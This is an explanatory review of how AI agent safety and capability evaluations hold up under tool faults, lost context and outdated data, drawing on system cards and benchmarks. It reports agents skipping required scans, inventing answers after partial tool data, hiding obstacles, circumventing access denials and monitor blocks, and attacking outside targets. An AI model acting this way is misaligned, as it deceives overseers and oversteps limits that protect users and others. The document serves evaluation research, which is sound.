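# Do pre-deployment safety evaluations hold when AI agents receive degraded inputs?

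## What do pre-deployment safety evaluations measure, and what is a degraded input?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Before a model is released, developers and government institutes test what it can do and how it behaves, mostly with tools that work. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, observe that the well-known benchmarks for tool-using agents all assume that a search returns a result and a file write succeeds. In ordinary use, services time out, files change after the agent last checked them, and histories grow too long to keep.

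The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves once people use it. Degraded inputs are one possible cause, and testers can reproduce them.

### An agent with a report to upload

The example used throughout comes from *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what agents do when a protective step fails. A company asks an agent to send a report to an outside service. The agent must scan the report for private data, check that the sender has authorisation, and then upload the file, using a separate tool for each step. Both checks must come before the upload because nobody can recall the file once it has been sent.

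The model works with the file only through tools. Software called the scaffold passes the model's calls to the tools and adds the results to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next step. By the time the agent is ready to upload, the context contains the company's rules, the user's request, the scanner's result and the answer about authorisation. If the scanner's result is wrong, the model can check it only by calling another tool.

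Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. One scaffold may retry a failed scan automatically, so the model never sees a brief outage, while another passes the error to the model. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the weakest of the five agents they tested, its success rate on timeout and error faults rose from as low as 30% to 100%.

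### Capability, honesty, refusal and obedience to rules

Evaluators measure several properties of an agent, and a good score on one of them says little about the others.

Capability is what the agent can do, which in the example is getting the right file to the right service. Evaluators measure dangerous capability in the same way, using tasks they would prefer the model to fail, such as breaking into a network. A low score on these tasks is reassuring, and a developer may cite it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A fault that lowers scores makes any agent look less capable, so on these tasks it makes a dangerous agent look safer.

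Honesty about results means that the agent's account of its work matches what happened. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may confirm a booking at the end of its transcript even though the database contains no reservation. The uploading agent may likewise report a completed scan when the scanner never finished.

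The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. For example, if a user asks an agent to post a colleague's medical file on a public website, the agent should decline regardless of how well its tools work.

Rule-following tests measure whether an agent obeys rules while carrying out legitimate requests. For example, a company may want a report sent, but only after a scan. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that safety evaluation in machine learning has focused largely on harmful requests and flattery of users. They distinguish this from the damage an agent does while failing a legitimate task. To measure that damage in simulated customer service, they used a language model to search each run for breaches such as a skipped identity check or a wrong refund.

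Now suppose the scanner times out. If the agent uploads the report anyway, it completes the task but breaks the rule, and it may or may not disclose that the scan failed. If it stops and explains why, it has followed the rule and been honest, but a test that counts completed tasks will record a failure. The refusal rate may not change, since a model can often decline a harmful request before it calls any tool. It could change when the harm is visible only in the file, because a failed scan removes the evidence that would have led the agent to refuse.

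Ma and colleagues tested seven models, from series first released between 2024 and 2026, on file, upload and database tasks, and made protective services fail in some runs. In 50 runs, the agent dropped a required protection after a fault, but it still completed the task in 39 of them. Those 39 runs would count as successes if scored only on completion.

Whether agents admit failure also depends on the kind of fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports an experiment with nine types of fault in working file systems, databases and web servers. Agents invented an answer in up to 38% of runs when faults returned partial data, but mostly admitted failure when requests were denied outright. A developer who tested honesty only with denied requests would therefore miss the faults more likely to make agents invent answers.

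### Five kinds of degraded input

An agent's input is degraded when it is incomplete, wrong, cluttered, outdated or missing, whether or not anyone intended it to be. The table groups degraded inputs by what the model receives.

| Kind | What the model receives | In the upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Open fault | An error message | The scanner times out and returns an error |
| Silent fault | A normal-looking result that is partial or wrong | The scanner reads 3 of 40 pages and returns "no private data found" |
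| Long or irrelevant context | The right information, among a great deal of other text | The rule about scanning sits above 300 pages of emails and logs |
| Lost context | A context from which something needed has disappeared | A summary of earlier work keeps "upload the report" and omits "only after a scan" |
| Outdated information | A result that used to be true | Someone edits the report after the scan, or withdraws authorisation after the check |

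Researchers study the first two kinds by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a chosen failure at a chosen point in a test run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) placed a layer of software between agents and their tools to inject four faults. Three of them (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. In the fourth, the call succeeded, but the layer changed the returned value by moving a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field, and left the result in its usual format. An agent can recognise an open fault by reading the error message, but to catch a silent one it has to judge whether the content makes sense.

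An empty result is a silent fault that is especially hard to interpret. If the scanner returns an empty list, it may have found no private data, or it may have scanned nothing. Mazumder and Lia test this case, and an agent passes only if it treats the empty result as missing information rather than a negative finding.

Silent faults also happen by accident, outside experiments. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents that occurred over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system. The failures that stayed hidden longest occurred where components connect, for example between the stored code and the copy in use. The study covers only one system, so it cannot show how common such faults are elsewhere.

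Testing systems under bad conditions is older than AI agents. Computer-vision researchers have long tested image classifiers on pictures with added noise, blur or fog, and software engineers inject faults into live services to find weaknesses before customers do. As Kraishan notes, these engineering tests measure whether a system recovers; tests of an agent can also measure whether it detected the problem.

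A long or irrelevant context still includes the rule about scanning, along with a lot of other text. No tool has failed and nothing is missing. Retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the context, can add to the excess text when the documents have little to do with the task.

Context gets lost in at least two ways. One is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier context with a shorter summary so that a long task can continue. Another is delegation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a "map-reduce" scaffold, which divides a question into parts, gives each part to a separate call of the model (a worker) and combines the answers. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, but in a sample of 150, at most five of the workers at any given position received the answer options. Most workers were therefore answering an open question, though nobody had intended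 to remove the options. Similarly, a worker told only to "upload this file" would not have the rule about scanning.

Outdated information is sometimes also a silent fault, as when the scanner returns a stored result for last week's version of the report. But information can also become outdated while every tool works as designed. If a manager withdraws authorisation a minute after the agent correctly checked it, the agent is about to act without authorisation. Bengio and colleagues name reliance on outdated information as a problem that may appear only in real use. One likely reason is that a test environment usually doesn't change during a run unless the tester arranges it, for example by having someone edit the report halfway through.

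One kind of degraded input can also cause another. A scanner that times out twenty times leaves twenty error messages in the context, the growing context triggers compaction, and the summary may omit that no scan succeeded. Tests rarely cover such chains. Mazumder and Lia, for instance, inject one fault at a time.

### Accidents and attacks

An attacker can degrade an agent's inputs on purpose. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read. Bengio and colleagues discuss such attacks separately from unintended failures, and Rabanser and colleagues restrict their measurements to natural variation and incidental faults. This report has the same limit. Attackers look for the input that does the most damage and try again when it fails, so good behaviour under accidental faults is weak evidence of good behaviour under attack.

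The study by Ma and colleagues falls between deliberate attacks and accidental faults. They describe an adversary who makes the scanner fail, perhaps by using up a request quota that several applications share. The agent would receive the same kind of error if ordinary heavy use exhausted the quota, so its response is informative about accidents too. The study is a poor guide to how often accidents would lead agents to drop a protection, because an adversary chooses which service to hit. Of the 50 runs in which agents dropped a protection after a fault, 41 had faults aimed at the protective service and 9 had faults placed at random, although the two groups were almost equal in size.

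### When a result carries over

A clean run is a test run with working tools, complete results and current data. Let p₀ be the rate of some behaviour in clean runs, such as the share of uploads that follow a completed scan, and let p_c be the rate of the same behaviour under a degraded condition c. The result carries over to c, within a margin δ, if

|p_c − p₀| ≤ δ.

The claim that a safety evaluation holds under degraded inputs means little unless it states the condition and the margin. "The scanner fails" is too loose a condition, because results can depend on how many times it fails. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protections in 7 of 36 runs when the protective service was set to fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it was set to fail three times. A usable condition would be that the first three calls to the scanner return an error and later calls succeed.

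Testers can only estimate the two rates, so the difference between them, including its statistical uncertainty, has to lie inside the margin. Gringras tested this for six models from February 2026, comparing direct questions with the same questions put through a scaffold. The margin, fixed before data collection, was two percentage points either way. A scaffold that let the model reason and call simple tools in a loop lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. That drop was statistically significant but inside the margin, so the average carried over. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points, which was outside the margin, so the average did not carry over. It is easy to mistake a non-significant difference for evidence that a score carries over, but a small study may have too few runs to detect a change.

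Averages over several models can also hide large changes in individual models. On questions that test whether a model resists agreeing with the user's opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower under map-reduce and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The average change for the two models is a rise of one point, well within the margin, although neither model's original score held under map-reduce.

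A safety result can carry over and still be poor, because carry-over measures only how much the result changes under faults. Ma and colleagues found that agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no injected fault. If the rate had been the same under faults, the result would have carried over perfectly and been no more acceptable. Agents also vary from run to run. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so comparing a single clean run with a single faulted one proves very little. Rabanser and colleagues also compare rates, but they divide accuracy under faults by clean accuracy, whereas the definition above subtracts.

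A ranking of models can stay the same even when their rates change. Suppose that agent A scans before uploading in 95% of clean runs and agent B in 85%, and that with an unreliable scanner these rates fall to 70% and 60%. Neither rate stays within two points of its clean value, but A is still the better choice. The ranking is enough for a company deciding between the two, but it doesn't help a developer who has promised 95%. Rankings can change too. When Gringras asked the same opinion questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with a different scoring method for each, GPT-5.2 came first in one and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

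## Which degraded conditions do published evaluations already test?

Before releasing a model, OpenAI deliberately breaks its tools to test it, and publishes the results in a system card, the report on safety testing that accompanies the model. In August 2025 these tests covered disabled tools and missing images. By September 2026 OpenAI had added misleading notifications, permissions that change halfway through a task, and replays of real conversations.

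### Broken tools and missing images

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to train GPT-5 not to make up information when a browsing tool is unreliable, as OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the model did not have. In browsing tasks, OpenAI switched the tools off or made them return error codes. In other tasks, a user asked about an image that OpenAI had removed.

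The pre-release tests used the same kinds of obstacle. In one, OpenAI deleted every chart from a benchmark of questions about charts, so an honest model would reply that it had no image to read. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. GPT-5's rate was also lower than o3's with broken browsing tools (11% versus 61%) and on obstructed coding tasks (17% versus 47%).

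A fourth test, AbstentionBench, was less similar to the training. OpenAI adopted it from other researchers, and it contains questions that are underspecified or have no answer. GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of these questions and o3 declined 44%, a much smaller improvement than on the earlier tests. The training may have taught GPT-5 to recognise particular obstacles more than to notice missing information in general, although AbstentionBench may also be harder.

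None of the four tests included a silent fault. This gap matters because the agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* were more likely to invent answers after partial data than after an outright denial.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simpler test of honesty. The model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship model, failed in 77.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. On a companion set of coding tasks, Sol made misleading claims, such as reporting checks it had not run, about four times as often as Astra.

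GPT-5's rate of 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8% come from tests with different criteria, so they are not evidence that honesty fell sharply between the two models. The earlier test counted deceptive answers, whereas a model fails the later one if it doesn't mention the search tool, even if it answers correctly from memory. OpenAI also ran the later test without an instruction, standard in its own products, that is meant to prevent such behaviour.

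Two versions of the same test can give quite different results. The GPT-6 Astra card originally listed Sol's failure rate on the search test as ten times Astra's. After OpenAI made what it called slight updates to several tests, the ratio in its published figures was almost 49. On another updated test, which measures attempts to get round a blocked command, Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. A difference of a few points between two system cards may therefore be due to the test rather than the model.

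Search also fails in ordinary use. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI's status notice *Elevated errors with search in Dots, ChatGPT Work, and certain ChatGPT thinking experiences* reported search problems in several products, including dots, a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. To imitate such long-running work, OpenAI gave Astra simulated deadlines of four minutes to a year. In 2.5% to 3.3% of runs, the model did not mention that the search tool was missing. At that rate, about 30 of every 1,000 search-dependent tasks during an outage would end in a report that does not mention the outage.

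A good result for one model may not hold for the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the two models it released in November 2026 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this kind of omission, under the name "Blocker Deception".

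### Errors that mean "stop"

An agent should usually retry or find another route after a timeout, but doing so after an "access denied" message can break a rule. OpenAI tests how agents respond to barriers such as denied requests and content restrictions in simulated workplaces, starting each run just after the agent has met one. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

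Astra did better when the barrier was a second model that reviews risky commands. After the reviewer blocked a command, Astra never tried to get around the block, while Sol tried in 5% of runs. The reviewer's message includes an explicit instruction not to attempt similar actions, which an agent may have to infer from an ordinary error message. This could explain why Astra did better here, though the two tests also use different tasks.

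OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned the specific cases. The tests are therefore better evidence of general behaviour than the broken-tool tests for GPT-5, which closely resembled that model's training.

A developer who combined timeouts and access denials into a single score for "handling tool errors" would lose this distinction. An agent that always persists would do well on timeouts and badly on denials, and an agent that always gives up would do the opposite.

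### Changes during a task

For dots, OpenAI wrote tests in which the environment changes while the agent is working, such as when a permission stops being valid. The agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 with an explicit permission change. In the other four runs, the limits of the task were somewhat ambiguous.

This closely matches the withdrawn authorisation in the upload example. But with only 17 runs, an agent that mishandled 16% of such changes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all.

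Another test gave the agent a chain of tasks in one persistent environment, with five or ten related tasks between the first and the last. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without anyone saying so, and it had to work out the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. Reviewers flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of the chains with five middle tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. They found no severe violations.

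Part of that increase is expected because a longer chain offers more chances to make a mistake. If every task carried the same independent risk, a violation rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply a risk of about 1.3% per task, and about 14% of twelve-task chains would contain violations. The observed rate was higher, at 19.7%. The longer history may have made each task riskier, but the excess could also be chance.

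The OpenAI test that comes closest to a silent fault gives the agent misleading notifications that encourage it to draw an unsupported conclusion or take an inappropriate action. The agent is supposed to check the underlying evidence first. Astra did nothing wrong in 151 tasks, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The agent in this test has evidence to check, but an agent given a partial scan that looks complete may have no second source that would reveal the problem.

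Files can also change during a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes agents that clean up their own edits in a workspace that users or other agents are also changing. An agent that relies on what it read earlier could delete someone else's work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to undo only its own changes and found that, after long runs, it did this much better than earlier models.

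### Missing instructions and missing facts

Sometimes every tool works but the agent lacks text that it needs. OpenAI tested agents with and without one such text, a confirmation policy that tells the agent when it must ask the user for approval. The agents worked in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 18.8% of runs without the policy and 8.0% with it. For unauthorised transactions alone, the policy lowered the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made much less difference for GPT-6 Astra, whose overall rate was 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it.

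This suggests what could happen if a summary of earlier work omitted the policy, though OpenAI did not present it as a test of lost context. The comparison is rough because an agent that never received the policy may behave differently from one that followed it for hours and then lost it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that omitting a single instruction had a larger effect. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

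Another language model simulated all the tools in this test, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might not be real. The institute does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that a target is simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about real systems.

Users also leave out information. GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on the consensus criteria of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked users for context much less often and was worse at asking when information might be missing, which a developer looking only at the total score would not have seen.

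### Replaying real conversations

In all the tests so far, someone chose the fault, whereas a replay starts from real conversations, including whatever went wrong in them. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 and removed identifying details. It then had GPT-5.4 write a new version of the last reply in each conversation, and used software to label the new replies.

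OpenAI estimated from these labels that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without any other safeguards, or about one violation in every 2,100 outputs. OpenAI uses such estimates mainly to check that a new model is not much worse than the last one.

The figure is an average over all conversations, and a rare condition can be far worse than the average. Let p be the overall violation rate, w_c the share of outputs produced under a degraded condition c, and p_c the violation rate under that condition. The violations that occur under c cannot outnumber all violations, so w_c × p_c ≤ p, and therefore

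p_c ≤ p / w_c.

Here p is 0.0466%. If one output in ten comes from a very long conversation, the violation rate in those conversations can be at most about 0.47%. If only one output in a thousand follows a failed tool call, the limit for those outputs is about 47%, which rules out very little. A replay can therefore be reassuring about common kinds of degradation but show almost nothing about rare ones, unless the developer reports a separate rate for each.

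OpenAI measured deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.4 in the same way. A rate from this method depends on how often ordinary users run into a broken tool. GPT-5's 11% came from a test in which the tools were always unreliable, so it is not comparable with rates from this method.

A replay gives the new model the earlier part of the conversation unchanged, including any natural degradation in the stored record, such as error messages, irrelevant text and outdated results. Anything that happens after the new reply begins has to be recreated. For example, if the model runs a live search, it gets current results rather than those from the day of the original conversation. OpenAI lists changes over time and the difficulty of reconstructing the original environment as limits of the method.

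This matters more for agents, because much of their work consists of new tool calls. OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tool results when it replayed tasks from Codex, its coding agent. This simulator could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace, but the agent would get a timeout or a partial result only if the simulator happened to produce one.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in this way. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It flagged milder problems in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about internal use, since outside customers set different tasks.

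To test how realistic the replays were, OpenAI had another model pick the real run from a pair. The model chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from a mixture of models.

The choice of tasks may also have removed some of the worst conditions. OpenAI could replay only tasks whose conversation and workspace it could recover, which may have excluded tasks with lost or damaged files. Each replay also covers only the last turn, so Astra started from an earlier model's history and did not have to work with any mistakes it would have made earlier in the task.

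### Conditions covered in two system cards

If a system card reports no result for a test, the developer may not have run the test, or may have run it without publishing the result. OpenAI sometimes says which. In the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI states that it did not repeat its safety tests on the "pro" version because it considered the results for the standard reasoning version a close enough guide. The pro version therefore counts as "not tested".

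The table uses "not reported" where a card's sections on deception and alignment contain no result for a condition, though OpenAI may have tested it. No condition in the table qualifies as "not tested". The table leaves out the replays because the replayed conversations may contain any of these conditions in unknown numbers. Both cards are from OpenAI, so they don't show what other companies test.

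| Condition | GPT-5 card (2025) | GPT-6 Astra card (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Open fault | Broken browsing tools: 11% deceptive answers | Search unavailable: 1.6% did not mention it. Access barriers: 19% tried to get round them |
| Missing image or file | Charts removed: 9% deceptive answers | Not reported |
| Silent fault | Not reported | Partly: misleading notifications, 0 failures in 151 tasks |
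| Long or irrelevant context | Not reported | Chains of 7 and 12 tasks: violations in 8.6% and 19.7% |
| Lost context | Not reported | Partly: 3.4% harmful or unauthorised outcomes without the confirmation policy, 3.0% with it |
| Outdated information | Not reported | Changes during a task: 45 of 49 runs passed |

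## Do capability scores hold when tools fail?

OpenAI's broken-tool tests mostly measure whether an agent is honest and stays within its limits. Other researchers have measured whether it still finishes the task, and their results vary widely. In one study, most agents did almost as well with faulty tools as with working ones. In another, faulty tools cut a small model's score by nearly two-thirds. Much of the variation comes from how many faults reach the agent and whether retrying works.

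### The fault-robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues express the loss as a ratio. If p₀ is the success rate in clean runs and p_c the success rate under faults, fault robustness is

R = min(p_c / p₀, 1).

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks in clean runs and 60% under faults has R = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Dividing by the clean rate is meant to separate reliability from capability, so that a weak agent can still score high if it copes well with faults.

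Dividing an agent's score with tool faults by its score without them also hides how weak the agent is. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on customer-service and function-calling tasks, with and without tool faults. On telecom tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 21.1% to 19.3% when faults were added, and MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 91.2% to 71.1%. The ratios are 0.91 and 0.78, so Qwen3-4B looks more robust, but MiniMax-M2.5 completed more than three times as many tasks under faults.

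Capping the ratio of success under faults to success in clean runs at 1 hides improvements. On 50 airline tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 32% in clean runs to 38% under faults, a ratio of 1.19 that the cap reduces to 1. The rise is probably due to chance, but chance also lowers scores, and the cap removes only the upward errors. Even if faults had no effect, the average capped ratio over many agents would therefore be below 1. Publishing both success rates next to the ratio avoids these problems.

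### What a second attempt is worth

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. About 90% of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, and 5% were partial results. Most models had ratios near 1 on τ-bench and high ratios on GAIA. Differences between models were much clearer when the researchers reworded the user's request than when they introduced tool faults.

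A 20% fault rate sounds severe, but its effect depends on retries. Suppose a task needs ten calls and each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2. All ten succeed first time in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of runs. With one retry, a call fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.04, and the agent gets through all ten calls in about 66% of runs. In general, with n calls, failure probability q and r retries per call, the chance of getting through is

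(1 − q^(r+1))^n.

This formula assumes that every fault is temporary. If one of the ten tools is down for the whole task and nothing can replace it, the chance of success is zero no matter how often the agent tries. The last column of the table shows a milder case, in which one fault in ten never clears and the rest are temporary.

| Retries allowed per call | All faults temporary | One fault in ten permanent |
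|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 66% | 56% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% |

Silent faults break the calculation too, because they give the agent no obvious reason to call the tool again.

In the test by Rabanser and colleagues, many retries seem to have happened before the agent saw any error. Their text describes the retries as the agent's, but in the published pseudocode the fault injector makes them. After a fault, it tries the call up to three more times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and returns an error only if all three attempts fail. The share of calls that reach the agent as faults is then

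0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2%. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, an agent making ten calls would see no fault at all in 81% of runs. Even an agent that gave up at the first error would have a ratio of about 0.81. Partial results would reach the agent in roughly one call in a thousand.

The high ratios are therefore good evidence that agents cope with rare, brief errors, but little evidence of how they handle frequent or lasting ones. Rabanser and colleagues note that the faults they tested cover only a small part of what deployed agents encounter.

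### Frequent and lasting faults

Chen and colleagues ran a much harder test, in which each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault and about a third of the faults were silent. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. They describe the test as deliberately severe, not as an estimate of how often real services fail.

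Qwen3-4B completed about 64% of retail tasks in clean runs, 53.2% with faults in 5% of calls, 35.3% at a 20% fault rate and 21.6% at 40%. At the 5% rate, it kept about 83% of its clean score. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the fault rate, even this small model would keep about 93% at a 2% rate. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. At a nominal 20% rate, Qwen3-4B kept only 55% of its clean score, but the test setup did not retry failed calls for it.

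Most of the open faults in this test were easy to get past, because a tool never failed at random more than twice in a row and a third attempt always worked. But Chen and colleagues also blocked some tools for a whole task, and the agent then had to find the same information with a different tool.

Qwen3-4B often gave up too early to recover from faults. In one run, its first call returned garbled text and it immediately transferred the customer to a human, although it could have looked the customer up by email address. The model averaged 10.3 steps per task under faults and 11.9 in clean runs, even though recovering from faults should take extra steps.

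Chen and colleagues added a list of alternative tools to the prompt, along with instructions such as to retry at least once before doing anything else. This raised the model's success rate under faults from 23.2% to 33.7% without retraining. In a separate comparison, giving the model five more tools that reach the same data by other routes raised its score from 20.1% to 31.9%. A capability score under faults therefore depends on the prompt and the available tools as well as on the model. With the original tools, the best combination of guidance and further training reached only 40.8%, well below the model's score without faults.

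*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) illustrates lasting faults with simple rule-based programs instead of language models. The programs completed about half of the tasks with timeouts, but none of those with rate limits or authorisation faults. Raising the limit from 4 tool calls per task to 32 left overall success at 25%. These programs cannot change their plans as a language model might, so the result shows only that extra attempts achieve little when the same call keeps failing.

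Sometimes tool failures leave an agent with no way to reach the answer, and it should stop and ask for help. Chen and colleagues created such tasks for training but left them out of their scores, because stopping earns no credit on the benchmarks they used.

Extra attempts also achieve little if the agent misunderstands the fault. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that had tool faults but could still be solved. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower with faults than with working tools.

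Tian and colleagues then gave the models a second chance on the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by only 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The models could often recover once they knew the problem, but a deployed agent would rarely get such a hint, because it came only after a grader had marked the answer wrong.

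### Error messages and altered results

Rabanser and colleagues used mostly open faults, which might explain their high ratios if silent faults do more damage. The other studies only partly support the idea that silent faults are more damaging.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that capability scores drop when tools fail. It collected 15,456 responses from seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that each need a single tool call. The average success rate was 97.9% in clean runs. It fell to 68.8% when the tool timed out, became unavailable or gave confusing feedback, and to 45.5% when the tool's output was incomplete, rearranged or wrong. Changing the tools' names and descriptions lowered it only to 91.8%.

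Both of the larger drops overstate how badly an agent would do in practice. After a runtime fault, the model could not call the tool again. It had to state what had happened, whether to retry, what kind of failure it was and what the final result should be, and a mistake on any of these could fail the item. The models were right about whether to retry 94.9% of the time but gave the right final result only 73.8% of the time. An agent that could act on its correct decision to retry might have done much better.

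Some of the altered outputs no longer contained the answer. Success was lowest, at 14.2%, when parts of the returned evidence were missing. A human annotator checked 60 of these items and found that in 13 of the 20 most severe cases, not even part of the answer could be recovered from the output. Low scores on such items partly measure how much information the testers removed. An agent that correctly reported that the data were missing would still fail.

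Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Qwen3-4B. It succeeded in 12.4% of tasks with timeouts and 6.2% with server errors, compared with 20.6% with partial data and 33.8% with wrong values. In their test, timeouts and server errors stopped the tool call, while the silent faults let it go through and changed only what the agent saw. The altered detail may not have mattered for the task. Qwen3-4B also tended to give up after an error, which probably added to the difference.

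The recovery guidance removed most of this gap. A fuller version that included statistics on past recoveries raised success to between 31% and 37% for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, but success fell slightly, to 29.2%, for wrong values. Advice to retry helps mainly when the agent can see that something has failed.

Tian and colleagues also found large differences among faults. The models they tested averaged 58.1% when a correct result arrived in an unexpected format, about 33% when a tool timed out or crashed, and 26% when something between the agent and the tool dropped or changed part of the request. Not every fault suited every task, so the groups contained different tasks, and differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Even so, open errors such as timeouts and crashes can be very damaging when nothing retries the call automatically.

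Outdated results, which were once correct, are the least tested kind of tool failure. Chen and colleagues compared ten benchmarks and found that only their own included them. ReliabilityBench, for instance, covers timeouts, rate limits, malformed responses, changed formats and partial data, but not outdated results. A score from such a benchmark doesn't show how the agent would handle outdated data. A completed task also doesn't show that the agent noticed a fault that produced no error, since the agent may not have needed the altered detail.

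### Longer tasks

The retry formula predicts that longer tasks are more likely to fail, because every extra call can fail. With a 20% failure rate and one retry per call, the chance that every call eventually succeeds falls from 66% for ten calls to 13% for fifty. With three retries per call, the chance for fifty calls is 92%.

In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how tool failures affect an agent's performance on long planning tasks. The agent fills gaps in a timetable, for example by choosing courses that fit limits on price and workload. The researchers rejected tool calls at random, with probability 0.1 or 0.3, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B worked on 54 course-planning tasks. The model scored 81.5% on these tasks when no calls were rejected. Its performance fell noticeably at the 0.1 rate and further at 0.3, especially on the hardest and longest tasks. They show the drops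 in a heatmap without an overall score, and they tested only this model with rejected calls.

Across the benchmark's six subjects, the model took an average of 156 steps per task. If each step is a tool call, a rejection rate of 0.1 means about 16 rejections per task on average. If all 156 calls were necessary, an agent that retried each rejected call at most once would complete only 21% of runs, and one that retried up to twice would complete 86%. The agent's queries and checks are also limited. If rejected calls count toward these limits, an agent could retry sensibly and still run out before it finishes.

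Evidence from the other studies is less clear. Tian and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 solved 49.0% of tasks with up to three tools and 33.5% of those with five or more, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 44.2% to 42.2%. They did not report clean scores for the same groups, so the tasks with more tools may have been harder anyway. Rabanser and colleagues found no clear link between fault robustness and difficulty on GAIA, where the hardest questions take at least six steps. But so few faults reached the agent that their test was unlikely to detect a link.

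### Different models with the same clean score

Stronger models often handle tool faults better, but their scores on fault-free tests are a poor predictor of how much better. The table shows results from Chen and colleagues on one set of 473 retail tasks.

| Model | Clean | With faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9% | 25.2% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 41.9% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 49.1% | 0.70 |
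| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.8% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0% | 54.1% | 0.73 |
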